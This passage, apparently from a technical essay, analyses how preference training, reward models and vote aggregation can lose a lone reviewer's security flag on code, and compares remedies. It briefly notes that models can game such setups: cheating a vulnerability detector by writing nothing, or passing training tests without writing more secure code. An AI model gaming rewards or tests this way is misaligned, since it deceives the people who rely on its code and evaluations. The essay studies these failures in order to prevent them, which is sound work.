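All of these models assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, given the true label and any difficulty term in the model. Suppose the four silent reviewers in the worked example are copies of one AI judge that always give the same verdict. Their four silences then contain no more information than one and should be counted once, which raises the probability of a flaw from 30% to 44%. In the model with one accuracy figure per reviewer, the same correction raises it from 0.0015% to 6%.

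Counting copies as independent reviewers can also create a confident false alarm. If the four copies flag an answer and the expert stays silent, the Dawid–Skene calculation gives a 98% probability of a flaw, compared with 5% when the copies are counted as one reviewer.

Shared mistakes also limit Dawid–Skene when the judges are real AI models rather than exact copies. On the language task where nine judges were worth about two independent votes, Kohli found that Dawid–Skene was 70.7% accurate, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%. On another task, it did slightly better than the majority. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to estimate the judges' skill, the methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges.

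Some Bayesian methods model the overlap directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics that describes how neighbouring particles influence each other. In its general form, the log of the odds that an answer is flawed is

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the answer and 0 otherwise. The constant b₀ includes the base rate, aⱼ is the weight of judge j's flag, and bⱼₖ is an adjustment for when judges j and k both flag the answer. If two judges tend to raise the same false alarms, the adjustment can be negative, so that the second judge's flag adds little.

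If judges' votes are correlated in the same way on flawed and sound answers, the pair terms disappear, and the best rule is a weighted vote with corrected weights. If the correlations differ, whether pairs of judges agree is also evidence about the answer. In an extreme example from the research, each judge flags half of the flawed answers and half of the sound ones, so a single vote gives no evidence of a flaw. But the judges tend to vote the same way on flawed answers and not on sound ones. A method that assumes independence can't tell the two apart, however many judges there are, while one that uses how lopsided the vote is can become almost perfect.

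That example is artificial, but the researchers also show that the problem can persist when each judge is better than chance. In another example with three judges, assuming independence gives the wrong label with near certainty, even with the correct error rates for each judge. Their method outperformed the standard ones on judgements of relevance, toxicity and summaries, but they didn't test it on code.

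An older model called EBCC may suit security better. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) introduced it. EBCC divides each true class into subtypes and models the relationships between reviewers within them (*Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information*, 2020). For code, one subtype might contain injection flaws and another access control flaws. If four reviewers all miss access control flaws, their agreement that such an answer is safe would no longer count as four independent pieces of evidence.

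EBCC had the highest average accuracy of ten methods on 17 datasets, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method detects rare flaws. EBCC also has to infer the subtypes from the votes. If only one reviewer ever flags access control flaws, the votes may not contain enough information to distinguish that subtype from the reviewer's false alarms.

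## What happens to the flag when preferences train a model?

Preference training turns the fifth reviewer's flag into one vote out of five, so the model learns to prefer the injectable login function. If the other four reviewers had no preference and chose at random, one informed reviewer in five would usually be enough to teach the model to prefer the secure answer. The result depends on how reviewers choose when they miss the flaw, and a fairly mild preference for shorter code can reverse it.

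### From votes to a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies leaderboards such as BigCodeArena's. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that a reviewer will choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives the natural logarithm of A's votes divided by B's. In the login example, four reviewers chose A and one chose B, so the gap is ln(4/1) ≈ 1.39 in favour of the insecure answer.

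That calculation assumes the dataset keeps all five votes. If it stores only "A wins", every record of this pair favours A, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. In practice, other pairs and limits on the size of the scores keep the gap finite.

The next stage of training usually increases A's advantage. Developers train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the textbook version, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If the model used to write the two answers equally often, it ends up writing A four times as often as B with w = 1, and about a million times as often (4¹⁰) with w = 0.1. Real training stops short of this, but if secure code won 20% of the votes, the model won't necessarily write it 20% of the time.

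Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation. This doesn't prevent the loss of the flag. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats the two methods as equivalent in its analysis because both fit the same formula to the same votes.

### Why a preference pair cannot record severity

The gap of 1.39 depends only on how many reviewers chose each answer. Suppose A's brevity is worth 1 point to each of the four reviewers who chose it, and the fifth reviewer expects A's flaw to do 100 points of harm. On average, choosing A over B is worth (4 × 1 − 100) / 5 = −19.2 points, but the fitted gap is still 1.39 in A's favour. The gap would be the same if the flaw did only 2 points of harm, and A would then be the better choice on average.

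One person's repeated choices could reveal how much they care, if people choose more consistently when more is at stake. But people labeling a dataset rarely compare the same pair many times, and a specialist would probably choose B every time, whether the flaw exposed one record or all of them.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this missing information can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit that a training method delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

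(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β is how closely people's choices follow their interests. At β = 5, someone with the strongest possible preference chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time. Even then the limit is about 2.5, so for some groups of users, no method delivers more than about 39% of the benefit that was possible. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

The login reviewers don't really have different interests, though. Four of them simply missed the flaw. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this situation better. In that model, the log-odds of choosing the insecure answer would be

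default − attention × (true advantage of the secure answer).

The default covers anything that sways people without careful thought, such as length or formatting. The true advantage is what reviewers would conclude if they took in all the relevant facts. With a default of 1.59 towards the shorter answer, the 4–1 split implies that attention times advantage is 0.2. The advantage could be 1 with attention of 0.2, or 10 with attention of 0.02. Both fit the votes equally well, so the votes cannot show whether a drawback is small or is serious but noticed by few people.

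Xing shows that the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of reviewers' attention, so reviewers who are a tenth as attentive must supply a hundred times as many votes. If the default is also unknown, no number of votes is enough.

As evidence, Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. In some cases, one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. These cycles were more common than chance would produce, and no single score can represent them. Uneven attention would produce cycles, but so would voters who care about different things, which makes this only weak support for the theory.

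### When the minority wins

Suppose 20% of reviewers recognise the flaw and always choose the secure answer, and the other 80% pick at random. The secure answer gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes. The reward gap is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 in its favour, and training can amplify that too. With w = 0.1, the model would write the secure answer about 58 times as often as the insecure one.

To find the point where this reverses, let s be the share of reviewers who always choose the secure answer, and q the share of the others who choose the insecure one. The insecure answer gets (1 − s) × q of all votes, and it leads when this is more than half:

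q > 1 / (2 × (1 − s)).

With s = 0.2, the threshold is 1/1.6, or 62.5%.

| Reviewers who always choose the secure answer | The insecure answer leads if more than this share of the others choose it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| One third | 75% |
| Half or more | Never |

In the login example, all four of the others chose the insecure answer, which is well past the threshold.

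Real developers' judgments came close to the 60–40 case. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of three developers on each of 207 pairs of programs. They counted "equally secure" results, 73.9% of the total, as half right, so the developers scored 59.7%. These figures imply that, when judging security, the developers chose the secure program in 47 pairs and the vulnerable one in only 7.

The result then depends on how those 153 ties are broken. If they are broken at random, the secure programs win about 60% of the pairs. If another tiebreaker favours the vulnerable program in more than about 63% of the ties, the vulnerable programs win overall.

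The HelpSteer3 rule of preferring the shorter of two tied answers is this kind of tie-breaker. When the secure answer is longer, as in the login example, everyone who misses the flaw and otherwise sees a tie should vote for the insecure answer. The secure answer would then win only if a majority noticed the flaw. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because reward models otherwise tend to learn that longer answers are better, though that bias would sometimes help security by accident.

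Careless votes may also lean in one direction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The half of annotators who rated similar requests less consistently gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

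This is a reason not to assume that errors cancel out, but it doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Part of the link may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The requests also weren't code comparisons, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Still, checking whether people agree with themselves seems safer than checking whether they agree with others, because a lone security expert could be consistent and still disagree with everyone else.

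### Preference learning as a Borda count

With only two answers, the one with more votes gets the higher score. With three or more, an answer can win a majority of votes against each of the others and still not get the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that each answer can have any score.

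Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer the secure login function to the injectable one. A third answer is a copy of the injectable function with clumsier formatting. Everyone prefers the original to the copy, and 60% still prefer the secure function to either.

| | Against secure | Against neat injectable | Against clumsy injectable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neat injectable | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
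| Clumsy injectable | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The neat injectable function gets the highest score because it easily beats its own copy, even though most reviewers would choose the secure function over it. This could well happen in practice, because a model's answers to one request often share a flaw, and each comparison between two flawed answers raises the score of the tidier one.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among those that reward models inherit from Borda voting. It also notes that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can write an enormous number of related answers, which change during training.

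A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids the problem with copies. It selects an answer, or a mix of answers, that no alternative beats in a head-to-head vote. In the table, that is the secure function. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method also has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. But a better voting rule can't help when most voters have missed the flaw. In the original pair, four of five reviewers chose the injectable function, so this method would choose it too.

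Borda counts also give little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Preference training would teach the chatbot to leave out the grants, even though a few students badly need that information. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

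One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. The login function that is vulnerable to injection would have a wide range, with high scores from people who like it and very low ones from those who see the flaw. Developers can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, which would favour the secure function.

They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one 25.1% of the time. The best version of the new method did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. All of the improvement came from using the bottom of the range of scores, since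 the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when average scores were used.

The method needs a dataset that keeps dissenting votes. Its task here was also easier than it would be with rare security flags, because half the comparisons came from people looking for harm. And it penalises any answer that divides people, so it might reject a secure login that asks for a phone code because some users find the code annoying.

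### Do reward models and voters prefer insecure code?

Reward models are much worse at judging security than whether code works, though they don't generally prefer insecure code. The best direct evidence comes from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which tested more than 40 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs. Most of the 991 security pairs consist of vulnerable code from a public project and the corrected version that replaced it. The table shows how often some of the models gave the better program the higher score.

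| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 73.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8% | 56.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained only on correctness | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained only on security | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on all five criteria | 91.8% | 93.3% |

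Even the strongest existing models ranked the vulnerable program higher in more than a fifth of the security pairs. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model built for code, did no better than chance.

The last three rows, which show the researchers' own model trained on different data but with the same size and design, are more encouraging. Adding pairs about security, efficiency and readability to the correctness pairs raised the model's security accuracy from 75.6% to 93.3% without making it worse at judging correctness. Naming the criterion in the prompt explains little of this gain, because a version trained without such prompts still reached 91.9%.

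The researchers' model had an advantage on this test because more than three-quarters of the security pairs came from the same kind of source as its training data, although from different projects and later dates. The test also doesn't measure how a reward model trades security against polish or brevity, the choice the login reviewers faced.

AI judges do well when the prompt tells them to judge security. On the 207 pairs that the developers found hard, several models from 2024 chose the secure program at least 98% of the time. The pairs were probably easy for them, since a static scanner had found all the flaws. Instructions affect AI judges as they do people. When Liu and colleagues removed the security criterion from the prompt, the accuracy of two judges they had trained fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9%. A general instruction that didn't single out security recovered most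 or all of the loss.

There is little direct evidence about public voting sites. Zhuo and colleagues asked two experienced programmers to rejudge 470 of BigCodeArena's comparisons. The programmers agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests the votes aren't careless. But they judged the programs by running them, as the voters had, so they would probably have missed the same hidden flaws.

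*WebCraftBench* (2026) compared automated tests of web applications with human votes on a copy of Code Arena, another voting site. Among the 50 pairs where the tests found the largest difference in quality, the human vote differed from the tests only once, favoring a polished application that crashed during its main task over a plainer one that worked. One vote in 50 is little evidence that people ignore faults they can see, and a vulnerability is much harder to see than a crash. The Stack Overflow scores in the first section, where insecure answers did better, are still the closest thing to a measurement of public votes on security.

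Training can also make a model's code less secure when nobody has voted for insecure code. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned two models on text unrelated to programming. Harmless text increased the rate of vulnerabilities by 16% relative to the original rate, and text with hazardous content increased it by 34%, while the code worked as well as before or better. Checking only the preference data could miss this, so teams should also test the finished model's code.

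### Separate scores and security tests

The most direct fix is to score usefulness and security separately. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. It then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a set limit, so extra polish can't compensate for exceeding that limit.

For code, this requires a second set of labels and someone to choose the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a few severe vulnerabilities can still get through. The labels also have to come from people or tools that can recognise the flaw, because if the same five login reviewers voted on harm, four would say there was none.

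Newer work on secure code often gets the second score from a trained detector. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out that a model can easily cheat such a detector by writing nothing. Its system therefore gives a high security reward only when the new code also keeps roughly the structure of a reference program, and it penalises very short answers. This is sensible, since many "secure" outputs in Tessa and colleagues' tests didn't work, but it may discourage good fixes that need a different structure.

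*SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines the two scores in a weighted sum:

reward = 0.6 × functionality + 0.4 × security.

When a reward is a sum, a good score on one part can make up for a bad score on the other. Suppose functionality is the share of tests that a program passes. A vulnerable program that passes every test and has a security score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.8, while a secure program that passes half the tests gets 0.7. In the pilot experiment, the security part had no effect because the static scanner found nothing wrong with any of the programs and gave them all full marks.

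A stricter approach rewards only programs that pass both a functional test and a security test. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) already uses this criterion to evaluate models on CWEval.

This approach requires someone to write the tests, and Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš point out that the tests need self-contained code that runs, which excludes most code in real projects. An all-or-nothing reward gives the model little to learn from if nearly every attempt fails. A team that trains on one set of tests also needs a different set to measure the result, because the model may learn to pass the training tests without writing more secure code.

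A trained scorer can assess code that a team can't easily run. *GoodVibe* (2026) reports that an AI judge fine-tuned on security-labelled code raised fewer false alarms without missing more flaws. A team can also use a scorer without retraining the model that writes the code. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), a security reward model chose among 20 answers to each CWEval task, and its choices were more often both correct and secure than the answers to which the generator assigned the highest probability. This method requires generating 20 answers for each one used.

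The fifth reviewer's flag also gives the flaw's location, which none of these scores uses. An ordinary preference for B marks all of B as better, including its length and variable names. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) instead applies preference training to the parts of the code that matter for security, which in the login function would be the line that builds the query. Datasets would need to record the location of each flaw, which a reviewer who writes a specific flag has already identified.

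### Rules and protected groups

Another option is to write the requirement down, for example "never join user text to a database query", and have a judge apply it before anyone considers style. Gârbacea (2026) similarly argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should adapt to each user's tastes, but within safety limits that apply to everyone. One programmer could then get terse code and another heavily commented code, with the same security rules applied to both. The paper doesn't test this on code. Rules also depend on what their writers know, so they work best for familiar flaws such as SQL injection, which most careful reviewers would catch anyway.

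MaxMin-RLHF, introduced in 2024, protects minorities more directly. It estimates a separate reward for each group of annotators, then trains the model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose the four login reviewers value A at 1 and B at 0.8, and the security specialist values A at 0 and B at 1. A's lowest value is 0 and B's is 0.8, so the method chooses B.

It would do the same for a group that was wrong or had unusual tastes, so it gives every group a kind of veto. Someone also has to identify the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers aren't enough to infer hidden types of reviewer, and that reviewers would have to rank at least three. A team can avoid that problem by recording which reviewers are security specialists.

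Keeping each person's labels separate doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from the minority. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three models to classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts that annotators disagreed about, the model trained on majority labels was 57.9% accurate, the one trained on the share of votes for each label was 57.7% accurate, and the one trained on each annotator's labels separately was 54.5% accurate.

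The third model averaged its predictions for the individual annotators, which may have let the majority outweigh the minority again. The disagreements were also about where to draw a line, rather than about a fact that someone could check. But when the third model was wrong about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels. Keeping annotators' labels separate could therefore help a team decide which answers need a closer look, even if it doesn't show who is right.

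## How can the reviewers who know be found?

The most dependable way to find reviewers who can recognise a particular flaw is to test them on code where the team already knows whether the flaw is present. Crowdsourcing researchers have also developed methods that don't need known answers. Most of these look for people who agree with each other unusually often, on the theory that people who know the answer agree more often than people who guess. This approach works well for quiz questions but tends to fail for vulnerabilities, because everyone who misses a flaw gives the same answer, "no problem".

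### Voting on bundles of answers

Li, Baba and Kashima (2017), in *Hyper Questions*, proposed voting on several questions at once. A guesser may match another guesser on one question, but they will rarely match on five. Baba, in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* (2018), explains the procedure:

1. Form bundles of questions, called hyper questions.
2. Join each person's answers within a bundle, so that A, B and C become "ABC".
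3. Find the most common joined answer for each bundle.
4. Split the winners back into single answers, count each as a vote for its question, and choose the answer with the most votes.

*Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, 2019) gives an example in which three experts and three guessers answer eight questions, each with five options. On the last question, two experts correctly choose E, but the third expert and two guessers choose C, so C wins an ordinary vote. That question belongs to 21 possible bundles of three questions. E wins 12 bundles, C wins 3, and 6 are tied. E therefore wins the final count, because the two experts who chose it also agreed on almost all the other questions, while the people who chose C agreed with each other less often.

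### Looking for unusual agreement

Kawase and colleagues' own method tries to identify the experts directly. For every two people, it counts the questions they answered alike. It then calculates P, the probability that an average pair would agree at least that often, and gives the two people a weight of −log P. The less likely their agreement, the higher the weight. The rest of the method works by elimination:

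1. Add up each person's weights with everyone still in the group.
2. Remove the person with the lowest total.
3. Repeat until one person is left.
4. Of all the groups along the way, choose the one whose lowest total was highest.

This group is the expert core, and only its members vote. A variant called Top-2 starts with the last two people left. If they disagree on a question, it adds people in reverse order of removal until two give the same answer.

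The researchers tested these methods on six difficult quizzes that Li and colleagues had collected from Japanese crowd workers. The table shows the share of questions each method got right.

| Quiz | Majority | Hyper questions | Expert core | Top-2 | Best single person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 70% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| English | 47% | 54% | 40% | 73% | 70% |
| IT | 76% | 83% | 76% | 80% | 84% |
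| Medicine | 67% | 85% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Pokémon | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 55% | 61% | 65% | 90% | 85% |

These are large improvements, and Top-2 sometimes did better than the best person in the crowd. But the quizzes had only 20 to 36 questions, so each question is worth 3 to 5 percentage points. The expert core also did worse than the majority in English. The conditions were favourable too, because everyone answered every question and each question had at least three wrong options for the guessers to spread across.

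### When everyone who is wrong gives the same answer

Both methods assume that non-experts answer at random, though Kawase and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts may not be completely random. They suggest shuffling the options to deal with people who always choose the first one, but shuffling would not help with people who always choose "no problem", wherever it appears.

To see what happens with flags, take the reviewers from the Bayesian example, where 5% of answers are flawed. Specialists have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and ordinary reviewers have 0.20 and 0.98. If they review independently, each pair should agree this often:

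| Pair | On flawed answers | On sound answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 82% | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| A specialist and an ordinary reviewer | 26% | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Two ordinary reviewers | 68% | 96.1% | 94.7% |

The expert core would keep the ordinary reviewers and remove the specialists. Two specialists agree more often than two ordinary reviewers only if more than about 28% of the answers are flawed. Even then, the ordinary reviewers may still be kept because there are more of them.

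Hyper questions fail when four of five reviewers never flag anything, because those four give identical answers to every bundle and outvote the fifth each time. Top-2 has a similar problem. With only two possible answers, if the two highest-ranked people disagree, the third must agree with one of them, so the method becomes a majority vote among the top three.

A team could make these methods more suitable by asking a question with many possible answers, such as which line an attacker would target and with what input. People who know the flaw should name the same line, while other people's answers should vary. But people can also agree on a wrong answer. In the holiday experiment by Braz and colleagues, some participants mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

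AI models seem especially prone to making the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though some of that is probably luck, since one of 15 models will often guess correctly.

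### Asking reviewers to predict the vote

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The rule doesn't need wrong answers to be spread across different options.

Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. "Yes" wins the vote but gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses "no". Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two groups were about equally confident.

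Now suppose 100 reviewers judge a program and 20 of them flag it. The 20 predict, on average, that 20% of reviewers will flag it, and the other 80 predict 5%. The average prediction is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

The flag wins because it gets 20% of the votes, well above the predicted 8%, while "no problem" gets 80%, below the predicted 92%.

Suppose reviewers know that 20% of people flag programs with this flaw and 2% flag sound programs by mistake, but they don't know which kind this program is. Their predictions of how many people will flag it should then fall between 2% and 20%. If the program is flawed, about 20% will flag it, which is more than the average prediction, and if it is sound, about 2% will, which is less. The rule therefore works even if most reviewers miss the flaw, as long as they flag flawed programs more often than sound ones.

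That argument holds only for a large panel. Among five reviewers, a single flag is 20% of the vote, which exceeds an average prediction of 8%, so the rule would accept any flag, right or wrong. If each reviewer has a specificity of 90% and errs independently, 41% of sound answers will get at least one flag.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. They also tested it on dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and on art prices.

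The art experiment is probably the closest to security review, because people reasonably assume that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, much as reviewers assume that working code is safe. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of giving a price above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a high price needed about 25% of the votes instead of 50%.

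Later tests on predicting future events gave less impressive results. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the rule with majority voting in three preregistered studies. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
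| American football, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The gains are small. The best result among the election test's top scorers was three or four more correct races out of 110. Rutchick and colleagues describe an earlier football study by Lee and colleagues, in which the rule did worse than majority voting even among self-rated experts.

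Code review is more like answering the state capital questions than predicting the football games, because some reviewers may already know that a program is vulnerable, while nobody knows next week's score. This is a reason to expect better results for code, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Can specialists predict what others will miss?

The rule can work even when specialists' predictions are quite bad. In the example with 20 flags, if the other 80 reviewers predict 5%, the flag wins as long as the 20 who flagged it predict less than 80% on average. If the others predict 15%, the limit falls to 40%.

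Some specialists might exceed that limit by assuming that a flaw is obvious. Many of the people who found the SQL injection in Braz and colleagues' experiment called it easy to notice, and in that case they were right. Specialists may be better at recognising when a flaw is obscure, but this is a guess.

Ordinary reviewers could cause more trouble. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find the prediction difficult are likely to say 50%. If the rest of the panel predicts 8% on average, the flag loses once more than about 29% of the panel says 50%. Their general-knowledge study, which recruited people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, shows signs of this. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of its questions, compared with 22% in the other studies.

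A team could help by telling reviewers how often previous panels flagged similar code. It should also guard against reviewers who predict that nobody will flag the code just so that their own flag wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this.

### Ranking AI judges by their agreement

With AI judges, researchers can estimate the predictions without asking for them. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use each model's answer to predict the others', based on how the models' answers correlated on many earlier questions. In a simulation of two-answer questions, with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority voting, choosing the right answer 79.9% of the time rather than 85.1%.

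An inverse version of the rule did better, at 90.5%. It subtracts the votes an answer would be expected to get if the other models had answered differently. But the simulation is weak evidence about hidden flaws. The researchers assume that every model does at least as well as guessing, and they shuffle the labels so that neither answer is the usual one. This excludes judges that miss most flaws and call nearly everything safe.

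Their most accurate method that needs no answer key estimates each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others and gives more accurate models more weight. On UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7%. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of four strong models had picked the same wrong answer, it raised accuracy only from 17% to 25%. Balasubramanian and colleagues add that estimating how models' answers correlate can take a lot of data, and that the estimates may not hold when the questions change.

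Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, describes a method for judges that score answers on a scale. It assumes that each answer has one underlying quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores rise and fall with it. Among 14 AI judges, these weights correlated at 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each judge matched human ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations. With only 50 items, the combined scores also matched human ratings slightly better than Dawid–Skene's did.

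That helps spot a careless judge, but it could penalise a security specialist. In Ahn's illustration, two of three judges roughly agree about an item and the third gives it 0. The method ignores the 0 because that judge's scores are uninformative. A judge that gave 0 only to the injectable login could look much the same if the other judges were scoring style. Asking for a separate security score would help only if several judges could recognise the flaw.

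Using more capable judges may not solve this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that more capable models make more strongly correlated errors. Copies of one model can share even more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested groups of four copies on a task about understanding teammates. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate despite a hint, the other three did too 41% of the time, compared with 78% for the more capable Opus 5.5.

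In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, a majority of eight AI judges predicted human preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences. Agreement is more informative when errors are unrelated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 solutions to each problem. On one mathematics competition, this method chose a correct solution whenever any of the 12 was correct. However, mistakes in calculation can lead to many different wrong answers, whereas reviewers who miss a vulnerability all give the same one.

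### Testing reviewers on planted flaws

Gold items avoid the problem of shared silence because a reviewer's score doesn't depend on what anyone else says. The team mixes answers with known flaws into the ordinary work and counts how many each reviewer flags. If the true sensitivity is s and there are n flawed items, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is

√(s × (1 − s) / n).

With 20 planted flaws and a true sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the measured sensitivity would typically fall between 83% and 97%. But a team may only need to know whether someone recognises the flaw at all, which takes fewer items.

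| Planted flaws | Standard error at sensitivity 0.9 | Flaws needed to pass | Chance of passing at sensitivity 0.9 | Chance of passing at sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 3 | 99% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 11 | almost 100% | less than 0.1% |

Five flaws are enough to check someone the team already believes is a specialist, but they work less well for searching a crowd. If only 5 of 100 reviewers know the flaw, on average five or six of the others will also pass a five-flaw test, while fewer than one will pass a test with ten.

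The team has to choose these flaws on purpose, because randomly selected gold items would include too few.

Sound items matter just as much as flawed ones, because someone who flags everything will find every planted flaw. Suppose two reviewers both catch 90% of the flaws, but one wrongly flags 5% of sound answers and the other 40%. If 5% of answers are flawed, about 49% of the first reviewer's flags will be correct, compared with 11% of the second's. The second reviewer may still know a lot about security, but someone will have to check far more flags to find the same number of flaws.

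Measuring a reviewer's false alarm rate accurately takes many sound items. One false alarm on 20 sound items is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The corrected version of each flawed program makes a particularly good sound item, because a reviewer who flags both versions may have recognised a suspicious topic without understanding the flaw. The two models that flagged the Linux file system code may have done this.

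Every gold item also takes time away from real work. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculated how many gold items to use when people estimate quantities such as prices. If the team scores people only on gold items, the best number is roughly the square root of each person's workload, or about 10 items out of 100. Methods that also use agreement on the real items need fewer gold items, but they can do badly if their assumptions are wrong.

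The square-root rule probably gives too few test items for security. A test with ten flaws in each of six categories needs 60 items, not counting sound ones. It may be more practical to give reviewers one longer test at the start and a few new items later.

The test items should look like ordinary work, and reviewers shouldn't know which items are tests, because people look harder when they are warned that code contains a flaw. AI judges can take much longer tests than people, but a public benchmark may have been in their training data, so newly written flaws are safer.

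### Learning from checked disputes

Teams can also create gold items from real work by having a specialist settle some of the answers. *Answer validation for generic crowdsourcing tasks with minimal efforts* (Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for choosing which ones. After each check, the method re-estimates each worker's reliability, then picks another item that should improve the results or expose a careless worker. In most of the paper's tests, almost all the answers were correct after an expert had checked about 15% of the items.

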